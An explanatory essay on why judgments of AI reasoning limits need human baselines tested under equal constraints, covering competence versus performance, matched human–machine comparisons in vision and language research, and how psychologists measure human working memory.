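# Human baselines under equal constraints in judging the limits of machine reasoning

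## Why a machine's failure needs a human comparison

A human baseline is the score that people get on a test that researchers also give to a machine. Computer scientists and psychologists use baselines to judge language models, which are trained to predict text and power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Without a baseline, a score is hard to interpret. A score of 70% on a reasoning test is poor if nearly every adult gets full marks, but fairly good if most adults get half.

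Much of the writing on what language models cannot do has no human baseline, or has one that favors people. The usual inference is that if a model fails a task people would pass, it lacks the ability the task measures. Tang (2026) draws this inference in *BrainBench* from 100 brainteasers. One asks whether to walk or drive to a rental agency across the street when returning a rental car. The answer is to drive, because the agency needs the car back. Eight models answered every question ten times. The best, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, was right 80.3% of the time, and GPT-4o was right 39.7% of the time. Tang attributes the errors to reasoning deficits on questions that "any human would answer correctly in seconds". But no group of people answered them, and the paper lists the missing baseline among its limitations.

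People might get nearly every question right, and they probably would on the rental car question. Their score is harder to predict in the category that tests stereotyped assumptions, such as that a surgeon must be a man, because the old riddle about the surgeon fools people. The eight models averaged 51.7% on that category. Adults might score 95% or 60%, and a score of 60% would suggest that the models share this habit with the people who wrote their training text.

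When people and models take the same test, the people sometimes get more help. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2026) describes one such case. Yair Lakretz and colleagues found in 2022 that people beat language models at matching verbs to their subjects across nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen later pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models got the test sentences with no introduction. When Lampinen added a few examples to the prompts, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

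AI systems now solve open problems in mathematics, and most lists from 2023 and 2024 of things language models cannot do are already out of date. But people still infer limits on machine reasoning from models' failures, and that inference drove the long argument over a 2025 Apple paper on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi.

### How a language model answers

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes how likely each possible next token is. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The text the model can look back at is called its context window, and the model keeps nothing else from one run to the next. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues explain in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) that a chatbot seems to remember a conversation because the software feeds the earlier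 turns back in.

A language model asked for an answer gives one immediately, even if the problem needs several steps. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues included the intermediate steps in the examples in their prompts, and accuracy on a standard set of mathematical word problems rose from 16% to 47%. The steps a model writes before its answer are called its chain of thought. Millière and Rathkopf liken a direct answer to mental arithmetic and a chain of thought to pen and paper. They call the analogy loose, but theory supports it. A model of the usual design provably cannot solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass, and each token it writes adds to what it can compute.

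Developers have since trained models to write long chains of thought before they answer. These reasoning models have a thinking budget, the number of tokens they may use for the chain of thought. The budget can determine the result. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 shuffled lists of comparisons ("Amy is in front of Bob") that put between 4 and 1,024 people in a line, then asked a yes-or-no question about the two people at the ends. With the same prompts throughout, the model got 77.1% right with no reasoning tokens (guessing gives 50%), 97.7% with an average of about 1,000, and 99.9% with about 2,000. Someone who had tested only the first setting could have concluded that GPT-5.4 cannot put people in order.

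### Competence and performance

Linguists met a version of this problem sixty years ago when studying people's failures to understand sentences. Noam Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) gives the example "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out". The phrase is grammatical. The students recognized a boy, and the boy pointed out a man. Yet almost nobody follows it at first hearing, and a third layer makes it impossible to follow.

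Chomsky argued that English grammar allows clauses nested that deep. Its rules give the phrase a meaning just as they do for easier sentences, and no particular rule could exclude it without also excluding sentences that everyone accepts. The difficulty comes largely from memory, because the listener has to hold several unfinished clauses at once. So he separated competence, the speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of that knowledge in actual situations, with all their distractions and lapses. He called a sentence "acceptable" if people understand it at once, "without paper-and-pencil analysis". A patient reader can work the phrase out with paper and pencil. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) points out that the difficulty grows with each level of nesting and can change when a pronoun replaces the innermost noun.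 Both patterns fit a load on memory better than a grammatical ban.

The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) gives a contrasting case in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. An English speaker who cannot follow a sentence of Mandarin lacks knowledge of the language rather than memory, so scrap paper would not help.

Researchers now test language models on nested clauses too, and the results show how much a verdict depends on the set-up. In *Sparks of Pure Competence in LLMs*, Hardt (2025) used sentences like "The teacher the student the driver saw hit is happy" and asked who saw whom. Nine people answered four questions at each of three levels of nesting. GPT-4, already an old model by then, answered 200 questions at each of four levels, once with no examples in its prompt and once with five.

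| Level of nesting | Nine people | GPT-4, no examples | GPT-4, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.889 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.611 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 0.528 | 0.385 | 0.900 |
| 4 | not tested | 0.195 | 0.845 |

At levels two and three, GPT-4 is worse than people in one column and far better in the next. The human numbers are rough because they come from an informal survey of nine people. A model could also answer correctly by picking the two nouns just to the left of the verb, so Hardt asked about the next clause out, where that shortcut fails. With five examples, GPT-4 still scored 0.905 at level two and 0.980 at level three, but only 0.410 at level four, where it took 25 examples to reach 0.840. Hardt's interpretation is that the examples help GPT-4 understand the task, which lets it show a competence it already had. GPT-4 may instead have learned the pattern from the examples,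 and these data don't settle which explanation is right.

A related dispute concerned the response format. Vittoria Dentella and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models could not tell grammatical English sentences from ungrammatical ones. Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) reexamined the data in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*. People had scored 47.1% on the nested sentences, slightly below chance. They had answered by pressing one of two keys, whereas the models had answered in free text, which Dentella's team then coded as right or wrong. When given the same prompt as the people, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 outscored them under Dentella's scoring, though two older models stayed near chance.

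Jiang and Zhai apply Chomsky's terms "competence" and "performance" to their ordering task, but use them in almost the opposite way. They count a model as competent only if it answers correctly at every length and in every equivalent wording ("Bob is behind Amy" for "Amy is in front of Bob"). Both models fail this condition. GPT-4.1 got both wordings right in 97.0% of cases with four people in the line, but in only 56.8% with 1,024. On a separate set with 2,048 people, GPT-5.4 at high effort scored 94.0% on the original wording and 65.0% on the other. Native speakers fail the same condition on nested clauses by the second level, so by this standard they would have no grammar of English.

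Jiang and Zhai acknowledge that a failure does not reveal its cause, and they warn against concluding that a model has no useful reasoning abilities. Memory limits are also a weaker excuse for a model with the whole list in its context window than for a listener. Still, their main results include no human participants, and few people would do well on 1,023 shuffled comparisons read once without a pencil.

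### What infants and a chimpanzee add

Psychologists who study infants and animals took up the distinction between what a subject knows and how it performs because their subjects cannot say what they know. Firestone gives the example of gravity. Babies drop their favourite toys without seeming to care where they go, so an observer might conclude that they do not know that unsupported things fall. But babies also have poor control of their hands. Researchers therefore designed a test that needs no hands. They showed infants puppet shows in which an object either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air, and the infants stared measurably longer at the floating objects, as if something were wrong. Staring is indirect evidence, and "knowing about gravity" may overstate what it reveals, but dropping toys was clearly a bad measure.

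Some failures may reflect performance limits, but a failure can still be good evidence that a creature lacks an ability if researchers first remove the obvious obstacles. Chimpanzees who grow up around English speakers never learn to speak, but this alone proves little because their vocal tracts are unsuited to English sounds. Researchers therefore had a chimpanzee named Nim grow up in a human family, with human children, and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases, but his vocabulary stayed far smaller than that of children with the same exposure, and he never acquired the syntax that lets a signer build one clause into another. Since his vocal tract can't explain this difference, it is much better evidence than silence that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn a human language.

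Firestone calls these comparisons "species-fair" and wants them for machines too. Researchers could put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on people, or give each a version of the task that suits it. Such comparisons showed that infants had an ability they had seemed to lack and confirmed that Nim lacked one, and nobody could have known beforehand which result to expect.

### Two opposite errors

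Comparative psychologists have long worried about anthropomorphism, or crediting other creatures with human abilities on thin evidence. They traditionally guard against it with Morgan's Canon, the rule that one should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process when a lower one will do. People who study language models have good reason to share this worry, because fluent text makes it easy to credit a model with human abilities. But Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers doubt language models' good scores while taking their bad ones at face value. Psychologists who test people question both kinds of result, since a student may pass by cheating or fail from nerves despite having the ability.

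They name two forms of this opposite bias. Auxiliary oversight is the tendency to overlook causes of failure other than a missing ability. The cause may be an extra demand in the test. Asking a model which of two sentences is better English requires it to make an explicit judgment about grammar, and models often do better when researchers check which sentence the model assigns the higher probability. The cause may also be a limit on computation, such as a small thinking budget, or something inside the network. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that small networks trained on a form of addition had already developed a general method for adding while memorized answers were still spoiling the output. Scores on new sums recovered only after further training removed the memorized answers.

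Mechanistic chauvinism is the tendency to assume that if a model matches or beats the average person by a different route, its solution does not generalize. Millière and Rathkopf respond that a system that has learned a general algorithm for addition can add, whether or not people use that algorithm. A critic may reply that people are the natural yardstick because they are the only undisputed example of thinking in language. Millière and Rathkopf accept people as the place to start looking, but they do not require a system to resemble people to have the ability.

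Both biases rest on an idea of what people can do that is often too generous. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for scoring animals or machines against an inflated idea of human ability that comes from introspection and tradition. Psychologists have compared children sitting on a caregiver's lap with chimpanzees facing a stranger behind Plexiglas, and interpreted the gap in performance as a difference between species. Buckner complains that critics of AI examine the machine's score closely but give very little attention to how the human baseline was chosen and scored.

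Van Duijn and colleagues describe a "knowing-doing gap", in which a language model writes out a correct algorithm and then makes mistakes carrying it out. They note in a footnote that most of us can describe long division perfectly well and may still get 12345 divided by 42 wrong. Such mistakes are therefore not proof that the model never understood the algorithm.

An evaluator must also decide which obstacles it is fair to remove. Millière and Rathkopf count a demand as auxiliary when it lowers the score and is conceptually independent of the ability under test. An experiment can show that a demand lowers the score, but whether the demand is independent depends on what the ability is supposed to be. Grammar is an easy case, because few people think that knowing English includes being able to keep track of five unfinished clauses. Reasoning is harder, because keeping track of intermediate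 results while working on the next one might be an outside burden on a reasoner or a good part of reasoning itself.

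## How to set up a matched comparison

In a matched comparison, people and the machine face the same constraints, or constraints that researchers have shown to have the same effect. Firestone's three ways of setting up such a comparison come from research on computer vision in the late 2010s. Neural networks that named the object in a photograph were making mistakes that no person seemed likely to make, and several research groups wanted to know how many of those mistakes were due to the test.

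### Limiting the machine like a human

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose to make a machine go wrong. A tiny change to the pixels of a cat photograph can make a network label it a dog, while a person looking at the same picture still sees a cat. The network reads exact pixel values from a file, but the person sees the picture on a screen that may not reproduce the change at all, and their eyes blur everything outside the centre of gaze. Many researchers concluded from such examples that networks see quite differently from people, although the two had not received the same input.

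In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) added a layer to the front of ten computer vision networks that blurred images much as a retina does. They then searched for alterations that fooled all ten networks, and showed the altered images to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by a burst of random patterns. People had to press one of two buttons to label each image, for example as "cat" or "dog".

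People made more mistakes on altered pictures than on clean ones. To test whether the alteration had simply spoiled the image, Elsayed and colleagues also applied the alteration upside down, which adds the same amount of noise but no longer lines up with the picture. People did better with the flipped version, clearly for pets and vegetables but only marginally for spiders and snakes. In another condition, neither answer offered was correct. For example, people might see an airplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. In this condition, they picked the answer the alteration targeted more than half the time.

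Firestone credits the artificial retina with shrinking a difference between people and machines that others had attributed to deeper processing. But the experiment by Elsayed and colleagues does not isolate the retina's effect. They removed that layer only in an informal check on one cat picture, and they also limited the people by flashing the images. The alterations were visible on the screen, unlike the invisible ones that had started the argument, and people with unlimited time generally named the right object. Perhaps the brain's feedback connections make people more robust when they have time to look, or perhaps people with time are just as easy to fool, but by attacks that these networks cannot help find.

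### Limiting the human like a machine

The networks also had to answer from a fixed list, usually the 1,000 labels of the ImageNet photo collection. A person can describe an odd computer-generated pattern in any words, such as "some grey bars on a swirly background", but a network had to pick a label, and might pick "crossword puzzle" with great confidence.

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) limited people to the network's labels. They showed 200 people 48 adversarial patterns, each with the network's label and a label from another pattern, and asked which one the network had chosen. People were right 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a harder version, people saw all 48 labels at once and had to pick the one that described the picture. About 90% of them agreed with the network more often than chance would predict.

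That last figure makes the agreement sound stronger than it was. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and pointed out that with 48 labels, chance is one match in 48, so a person with two matches counted as agreeing. The average person matched the network on about 10% of the patterns, and none of the 335 people matched it on half. They then ran their own test with four labels per pattern, which put chance at 25%. When they drew the wrong labels at random, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time. When they chose wrong labels that shared an obvious feature with the pattern (for an orange curve the network called a volcano, the others were lighter, missile and table lamp), agreement fell to 28.5%. The network had been more than 99% confident when choosing from all 1,000 labels.

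Having to choose from a list explains some of the strangeness of the machine's answers, but much less than it first appeared to. Choosing between two labels, one of them random, is also a far lighter constraint than choosing among a thousand. The result depended on which version of the machine's limit the researchers gave people.

### Giving each its own version of the task

Giving people and machines the same materials is sometimes a problem. In 2016, Shimon Ullman and colleagues cropped and blurred photographs until most people could no longer name the object. One more small cut could turn a picture that nearly everyone recognised into one that few did. The share of correct answers fell by an average of 0.71 for people and 0.14 for machines looking at the same crops. Ullman's team concluded that human vision relies on features that the machines lacked.

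Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, objected that people had selected the crops. Each pair straddled the point at which people stopped recognising the object, so the procedure built in a drop in recognition for people but not for machines. When they repeated the search with a network selecting the crops, the network's drop was 0.99.

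The new procedure builds in a drop for the network in the same way, so the 0.99 is not evidence that the two drops have the same cause. But it does remove the reason for thinking that only people have a sharp drop. The crops that are useful to people still differ from those that are useful to the network, because people show only a small drop on crops that a machine selected. Firestone considers this a shallower difference, like that between a child who works for stickers and an adult who works for money.

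Researchers have since used the same method with language models. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), 50 people played a guessing game with a graphical display, while models played an equivalent version in text with the same instructions. The study compared both with a program that plays optimally. Models that reasoned at length matched or beat the people at drawing inferences, but not at sampling. An independent standard helps here because changing the format could make one version easier to follow without anyone noticing.

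### A difference that survived

A fair test can also confirm a difference, as it did with Nim the chimpanzee. Firestone's example for machines is judging whether two shapes are the same. Junkyung Kim, Matthew Ricci and Thomas Serre trained nine networks on visual puzzles. The networks easily learned to tell whether two shapes touched or whether one enclosed the other, but stayed at or near chance when judging whether shapes were the same or different. On one such puzzle, people needed six examples, while the best network was still at chance after a million. *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks* (2018) adds that newborn ducklings can learn sameness from a single example.

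Firestone checked this result against all three methods. Putting human limits on the networks would not help them, since people were already ahead. People and networks chose between the same two answers. The shapes were plain and not tailored to people, and pigeons and insects can do similar tasks. Firestone concluded that the difference was probably deep, but allowed that another test might still reveal the ability in the networks.

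Researchers have since closed most of the gap by changing the training, not the test. Funke and colleagues had already got good results by taking a larger network that had first learned to recognise photographs and training it on 28,000 images of the puzzles. They also noted that people come to such puzzles after a lifetime of looking at things. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues took a network that had learned from captioned pictures and trained it further on pairs of squiggles. It then averaged 97.8% on three other kinds of object. A network of the same design without the earlier training stayed at chance even on new squiggles.

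Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, retested the small networks that Kim had used. With ordinary training on ten versions of the same-different task, the networks mostly performed at chance. The researchers then kept the images and the network design and changed only the learning procedure, to one that trains a network to adapt quickly to new versions. With this procedure, the deepest network scored almost perfectly. When they left one version at a time out of its training and tested it on that version, it scored about 95% or more on seven of the ten and above chance on the other three.

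The finding that networks with ordinary training did not learn this relation still holds, but the claim that networks of this type have a "fundamental inability" to learn it turned out to be wrong. Even a gap that remains after a careful test may be due to the training rather than the kind of machine.

### The arithmetic of a gap

With language models the mismatch is often cruder than in these vision studies. People work with scrap paper and the model has to answer at once, or the other way round. The effect of such a mismatch can be written down. Let A_H(c) be the accuracy of people under condition c and A_M(c) the accuracy of the model. Call the easier condition c1 and the harder one c2. A study that tests people under c1 and the model under c2 reports the gap A_H(c1) − A_M(c2). Adding and subtracting A_H(c2) splits it in two:

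A_H(c1) − A_M(c2) = [A_H(c2) − A_M(c2)] + [A_H(c1) − A_H(c2)]

The first bracket is the matched gap, the difference between people and the model when both work under the harder condition. The second is how much people gain from the easier condition. The example below uses invented numbers.

| | With notes or written steps (c1) | Without (c2) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90% | 60% |
| Model | 85% | 55% |

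If people score 90 points with notes and 60 without, and a model scores 55 without written steps, a study that gave people notes but allowed the model no written steps would report a gap of 35 points. Only 5 of those points are a difference between people and the model under the same condition. The other 30 come from giving people notes.

Three of the four cells are enough for that sum, but the fourth, the model with written steps, is needed to tell whether the model depends on writing more than people do. Suppose the model scores 85% with written steps and only 30% without. The reported gap is now 60 points. Matching without notes leaves a gap of 30 points, and matching with notes leaves 5. Both matched gaps are correct. They differ because the model loses 55 points without written steps while people lose only 30 without notes, so the model depends on writing more, by 25 points. Hardt's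 study of nested clauses tested GPT-4 with and without examples but tested people in only one condition, so it doesn't show how much examples would have helped them.

Human scores vary a lot with the test conditions. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 153 people answer questions about pictures, 960 items in all. Each person saw some pictures for 80 milliseconds and others for as long as they liked, and read the question before some pictures and after others. Accuracy was 66.9% when people saw the picture for 80 milliseconds and then read the question, and 81.0% when they read the question first and had no time limit. Of 20 AI models tested on the same items, 13 beat the human score for 80-millisecond viewing, but only 6 beat the score for unlimited viewing. Few published baselines give enough detail for a reader to tell which of these comparisons was made. Among 101 reports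 introducing tests of this kind, Kang and colleagues found 52 with no human score and one that stated a time limit for its human annotators.

The model's score also changes with its token budget. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026), which tested comprehension of deliberately scrambled computer code, the strongest reasoning models beat the human baseline, but their scores collapsed when they had only a small number of tokens. A single score for either the humans or the models would have been misleading.

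A five-point gap means different things at different points on the scale. If people score 90% and the model scores 85%, the model makes 50% more errors than people do, but at 60% and 55% it makes only 12.5% more. A more important problem is that c2 stands for two different constraints, taking paper away from a person and taking written steps away from a model. You can't tell from the equation whether these are equally severe, so that needs a separate argument. For example, Elsayed's reason for flashing pictures at people was that a very short view is thought to leave the brain little time for feedback, which the networks lacked altogether.

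### What each result permits

If the gap closes when both sides work under the harder condition, the reported gap is no longer evidence that people have an ability the model lacks, because people do just as badly without their notes. This doesn't show that the model has the ability, since both sides may be guessing. On one set of pictures with small details, people in Kang and colleagues' study scored 48.0% after a glimpse, with two options to choose from, so a model guessing at random would have done about as well.

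Similar scores also do not mean similar methods. Funke and colleagues had people and a network tell closed outlines from open ones. People got 88% right and the network 99.95%. When the lines changed colour or thickness, the network's accuracy fell almost to chance, which suggests it had not learned a general rule for closed outlines. People who saw white lines in place of black still got 91%.

A gap that remains after matching is better evidence of a real difference, and the more alternative explanations the matching has ruled out, the stronger that evidence is. But the cause can't be identified from the gap alone. In the same/different case, the cause was training, which Firestone had not varied when checking that result.

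Matching the conditions can also reverse the gap, so that a model that trailed people in the original report leads them. This means that the easier condition had helped people by more than their reported lead, not that the model reasons better in general. *RAIL* (2026), a test of AI systems that work with sound, has a human reference score of 55.7% on its reasoning questions and 40.4% on those that need several steps in sequence. The scores are probably low because people had to listen and could not easily write anything down. *RAIL* treats the human score as a reference for that set-up, not as a ceiling on human reasoning. Calling a model's 50% on the sequential questions superhuman would again ignore unequal conditions, this time in the model's favor.

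### Which constraints to equalise

The right conditions depend on what the comparison is for. Researchers who want to know whether people and machines think alike have to control what information each receives and how each must answer, because otherwise they can mistake a difference in perception or typing for a difference in reasoning. They also need more than a total score. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, distinguish human-level performance, which means getting as many answers right as people do, from human-like performance, which means showing the same pattern of errors and uncertainty. A theorem prover can be human-level without being human-like, and making it copy human errors would only make it worse.

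Comparing errors also lets a researcher use several human conditions at once. Some of Kang and colleagues' models turn a picture into a fixed summary before they receive the question. Their mistakes overlapped most with those of people who had only glimpsed the picture, though about as much as accuracy alone would predict. Models that read the picture and question together tended to miss the same items as people who looked for as long as they liked, and this overlap was greater than accuracy alone would predict. Kang and colleagues rightly don't infer a shared mechanism from this, since some items may just be hard for anyone. Similarly, the reasoning models in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* tended to fail on the code that people found difficult, but the resemblance was loose, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.47.

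A different question is whether a method has a limit in principle, for example whether a language model can ever carry out a long procedure reliably. For this question, the machine's best condition matters most. If the model fails without written steps and succeeds with them, the limit is in answering in one pass, and the claim should be restricted to that. The human baseline matters less. It can show that a test is nearly impossible without written steps, so that failing it is little evidence about machines in particular. But if a model fails with every reasonable aid, the fact that people would fail too is no evidence against a limit. Gary Marcus made a similar objection in the dispute over the Tower of Hanoi, arguing that computers are supposed to do better than people at such things.

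The same/different example shows how hard it is to establish such a limit from failures alone. A researcher would have to rule out every aid and every way of training, and in this case the one that worked came seven years later. A proof can establish a limit, but only for the exact set-up it describes.

Someone deciding whether a system can do a job should let each side work as it would on the job. An accountant has a spreadsheet, and a model in an accounting firm would probably have one too. Both sides need the same task, the same scoring and the same amount of whatever the employer pays for, such as hours or money. An advantage that would spoil a study of minds may be useful here. Firestone notes that programs that beat professionals at video games could often see the whole map at once and react faster than any person. Those advantages make the games an unfair test of strategy, but the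 unfairness doesn't matter to someone who only wants to win.

Human scores can be badly wrong in either direction if they ignore display conditions. One published baseline for the pictures with small details is 98.95%, but Kang and colleagues' participants reached only 60.6% in the best of their four conditions, perhaps because the details were too small to make out on a fixed-size screen. Both figures may be accurate for their own set-up. People who inspect photographs as a job would zoom in. Kang and colleagues recommend either allowing zooming on such items or labelling the human score as limited by the display.

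### Whether the conditions can ever be equal

One objection to matched comparisons is that identical conditions are impossible. The time a person spends looking at a picture has no direct counterpart in a network that processes each picture once. Researchers also can't give a model a human childhood or remove its effects from a person. Firestone agrees that literal equality is sometimes impossible and sometimes silly. For example, psychologists who compare how rats and students learn from rewards don't use money to reward the rats.

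Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026), in *Just aware enough*, go further and propose testing very different artificial systems each in its own domain, then comparing the resulting profiles of abilities. They liken the problem to comparing crows with octopuses. A social bird and a solitary sea creature face such different demands that no single fixed test would suit both. They also think the term "human-level" wrongly implies a single scale.

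This is reasonable for a swarm of drones and a medical image reader. It is less convincing for a person and a language model answering the same word problem, where most of the materials can be the same. *RECON* (2026), a test of how well AI agents reason over long records, gives an idea of what is feasible. Three people answered 60 questions, each with a packet of about 12 pieces of evidence, some of them distractors. Two models then received the same questions and packets, and the same scorer marked everyone. This matches the input and the marking but not the time, since the hardest questions took people about 15 minutes each. Readers can still see which conditions were equal.

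Using separate tests for each side can also give researchers enough freedom to make almost any gap appear or vanish. Dujmović and colleagues shifted human agreement with the network by 21 points by changing only the wrong answer choices. The best protection is to choose the conditions for a stated reason before seeing the scores, and to report them. For tests of chemical and biological knowledge, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for AI developers' reports, requires developers to describe the conditions under which people were tested and any important differences from the AI's test. If they have no human baseline, they must explain why.

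Taking paper away from people shows how much of a score depends on it. The other objection is that the comparison is unfair, either to people, who lose their paper so that a machine can look good, or to the machine, which is judged by a test designed around human habits. Both complaints treat the comparison as a contest. They give another reason to measure all four cells, because the table then includes each side's best performance, including people's score with paper.

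### Testing people and AI together

Some researchers would rather not compare people with machines at all. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that testing AI alone against people alone encourages developers to build replacements for workers. They want to measure how much better people do with an AI than without one. They cite Gagan Bansal and colleagues, who found in 2021 that making an AI more accurate on its own can make the team perform worse, because its human partners find it harder to predict. A team score is more useful than a head-to-head comparison for a buyer choosing software that staff will use every day.

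Testing a person and a model together measures something different from testing the model alone, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge. If the two solve a puzzle together, their success does not show which of them could have solved it alone, so a team score cannot settle whether the model has a limit. Kulveit and colleagues would keep tests of AI alone as a cheap first screening, use simulated human partners while developing a system, and save tests with real people for systems close to release.

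Team tests also need matched conditions. If people working with an AI get an hour and people working alone get twenty minutes, the difference in their results combines the effect of the AI with the effect of the extra forty minutes. Using language models in place of people creates another problem. Kulveit and colleagues concede that these models probably show too little of the bias, fatigue and variety of real users. A simulated person who never gets tired or loses their place lacks some of the limits that a human baseline is meant to measure.

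## Human working memory and its effect on reasoning

Working memory is the store in which people hold information while they use it. Listeners run out of it when they hear a clause inside a clause inside a clause, and people in experiments have little else to rely on when they aren't allowed paper. Psychologists have been measuring working memory since the nineteenth century and agree that it is small, but they disagree about how small it is and what makes it run out.

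### How psychologists measure it

The oldest test is digit span. An experimenter reads out a list of digits, usually one a second, and the person repeats them in order. The span is the longest list the person gets right half the time. For young adults it is about seven digits.

Digit span tests only storage, but reasoning also requires people to work with what they have stored, so psychologists designed complex span tests that combine the two. In operation span, a person alternates between solving simple sums and seeing letters, then recalls the letters in order. *Offloading items from memory* (Morrison and Richmond, 2020) used a version with three to seven letters, as well as symmetry span, in which people judge whether designs are symmetrical while remembering the positions of up to five squares.

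In a third kind of test, N-back, a person watches a stream of letters and presses a key whenever the current letter matches the one N places earlier. The person has to add each new letter, drop the oldest and remember their order. Batteries of updating tests like this seem to measure working memory about as well as complex span does, although a single N-back score only weakly predicts a person's complex span score. Researchers have also given N-back to language models, whose memory has different limits.

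### Chunks

In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), which made the number seven famous, the psychologist George Miller asked what limits memory span. One possibility was the amount of information, measured in bits. A binary digit carries one bit, a decimal digit 3.32 bits and a word about 10. Someone who repeats seven decimal digits has held about 23 bits, so if the limit were in bits, the same person should manage 23 binary digits but only two words. Spans for the three are fairly similar, so Miller concluded that people store a limited number of chunks, where a chunk is the largest unit that the person already recognises.

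People can fit more information into a chunk by recoding it. Most people could not repeat the twelve binary digits 110010101001 after one hearing, but someone who has learned to read each group of three as a number from 0 to 7 can split them into 110, 010, 101, 001 and store 6, 2, 5, 1. Miller describes a man named Sidney Smith who trained himself to recode this way until he could repeat about 40 binary digits. With five binary digits to a number, 40 digits become only eight numbers.

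Miller suspected that the appearance of the number seven in so many experiments was "a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence". Nelson Cowan argued in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) that the real limit is three to five chunks. On this view, people recall seven items only when they can rehearse the list under their breath or group the items as they arrive, for example by storing seven digits as three or four chunks.

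In 2009, Chen and Cowan taught people some pairs of words before a memory test, so that each pair became one chunk. When people had to repeat the word "the" throughout the test, which blocks silent rehearsal, they remembered about three units, whether the units were single words or learned pairs. Cowan discusses this result in *The Magical Mystery Four* (2010).

Steve Luck and Ed Vogel avoided words altogether by using plain coloured squares. Their participants could hold only three or four, as the neuroscientist Edward Awh recounts on the University of Chicago podcast *Can You Improve Your Working Memory and Attention*. In a common version of this test, people see N squares for a fraction of a second. After a blank screen they see one square again and say whether its colour has changed. Suppose a person holds K of the N squares. With probability K/N, the test square is one of those and the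 answer is right. Otherwise the person guesses "changed" with some probability g. The rate of correct "changed" answers (H) and the rate of false ones (F) are then:

H = K/N + (1 − K/N)g

F = (1 − K/N)g

The number of items a person holds in working memory, K, can be estimated as K = N(H − F), where N is the number of items shown, H is the proportion of changes the person catches, and F is the proportion of no-change trials on which they wrongly report a change. For example, a person who sees eight squares, catches 65% of the changes and wrongly reports a change on 20% of the other trials has a K of 8 × 0.45, or 3.6.

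### Why the store runs out

That formula assumes that a person either remembers a square or knows nothing about it. Psychologists who believe in "slots" accept this assumption, because they think working memory has about four places, each holding one item precisely, and that people guess about the rest. Others think that people divide a shared resource among all the items, so each extra item makes the memory of the others vaguer. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* points out that with many items, very vague memories can pass for guesses. If so, K is a useful summary of performance but does not count anything in the person's head.

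Klaus Oberauer attributes the limits of working memory to interference, in which similar items held at the same time disrupt each other. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings* (2019), people remembered lists of words and then had to produce one of them, chosen at random. They made more errors on longer lists, but their wrong answers were usually other words from the same list and very rarely words that had not been on it. They remembered the words but lost track of which went where. If interference is the main cause, a puzzle about Ann, Anna and Hannah should be harder than one about Ann, Boris and Chloe, even though both involve three people.

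The two well-known estimates of working memory span, about four items and about seven, may describe different conditions. *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items* cites Stephen Grossberg's prediction of a span of about four without help from long-term memory and about seven with it. *A balancing act of the brain* instead treats four or five items as what adults usually use and seven as a reserve they can call on. It reports that activity in some frontal regions kept rising with difficulty up to seven items, which is suggestive but could reflect effort as easily as storage.

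For reasoning tests, the lower estimate of working memory capacity is probably the better guide, because a person solving an unfamiliar problem is too busy to rehearse and has few ready-made chunks.

### The student who could repeat 79 digits

In the late 1970s, Anders Ericsson and William Chase tested how far practice could raise a person's digit span. Their subject was Steve Faloon, whom Ericsson later described in the Nautilus article *Not All Practice Makes Perfect* as a thoroughly typical undergraduate. According to *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980), which all three wrote, Faloon's span rose from 7 digits to 79 over more than 230 hours of practice.

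Faloon, a runner, did this by recoding many groups of three or four digits as running times, so that 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the record for the mile. He then arranged the times into larger groups. When the researchers switched him from digits to letters, his span fell back to about six. So Faloon had learned a way of storing digits, and his working memory was probably no bigger than before.

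Chase and Ericsson later proposed that experts store information in long-term memory with cues that let them retrieve it almost at once. They found the same ability in other trades. Expert mental calculators tend to have digit spans two or three times the normal length, though they never set out to memorise digits, and skilled telegraph operators could write down Morse code while lagging 15 to 20 words behind. *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory* reports the effect in people other than Faloon. Two people with average spans learned to turn digits into historical dates or concrete nouns, and eventually could repeat 80 to 90 digits.

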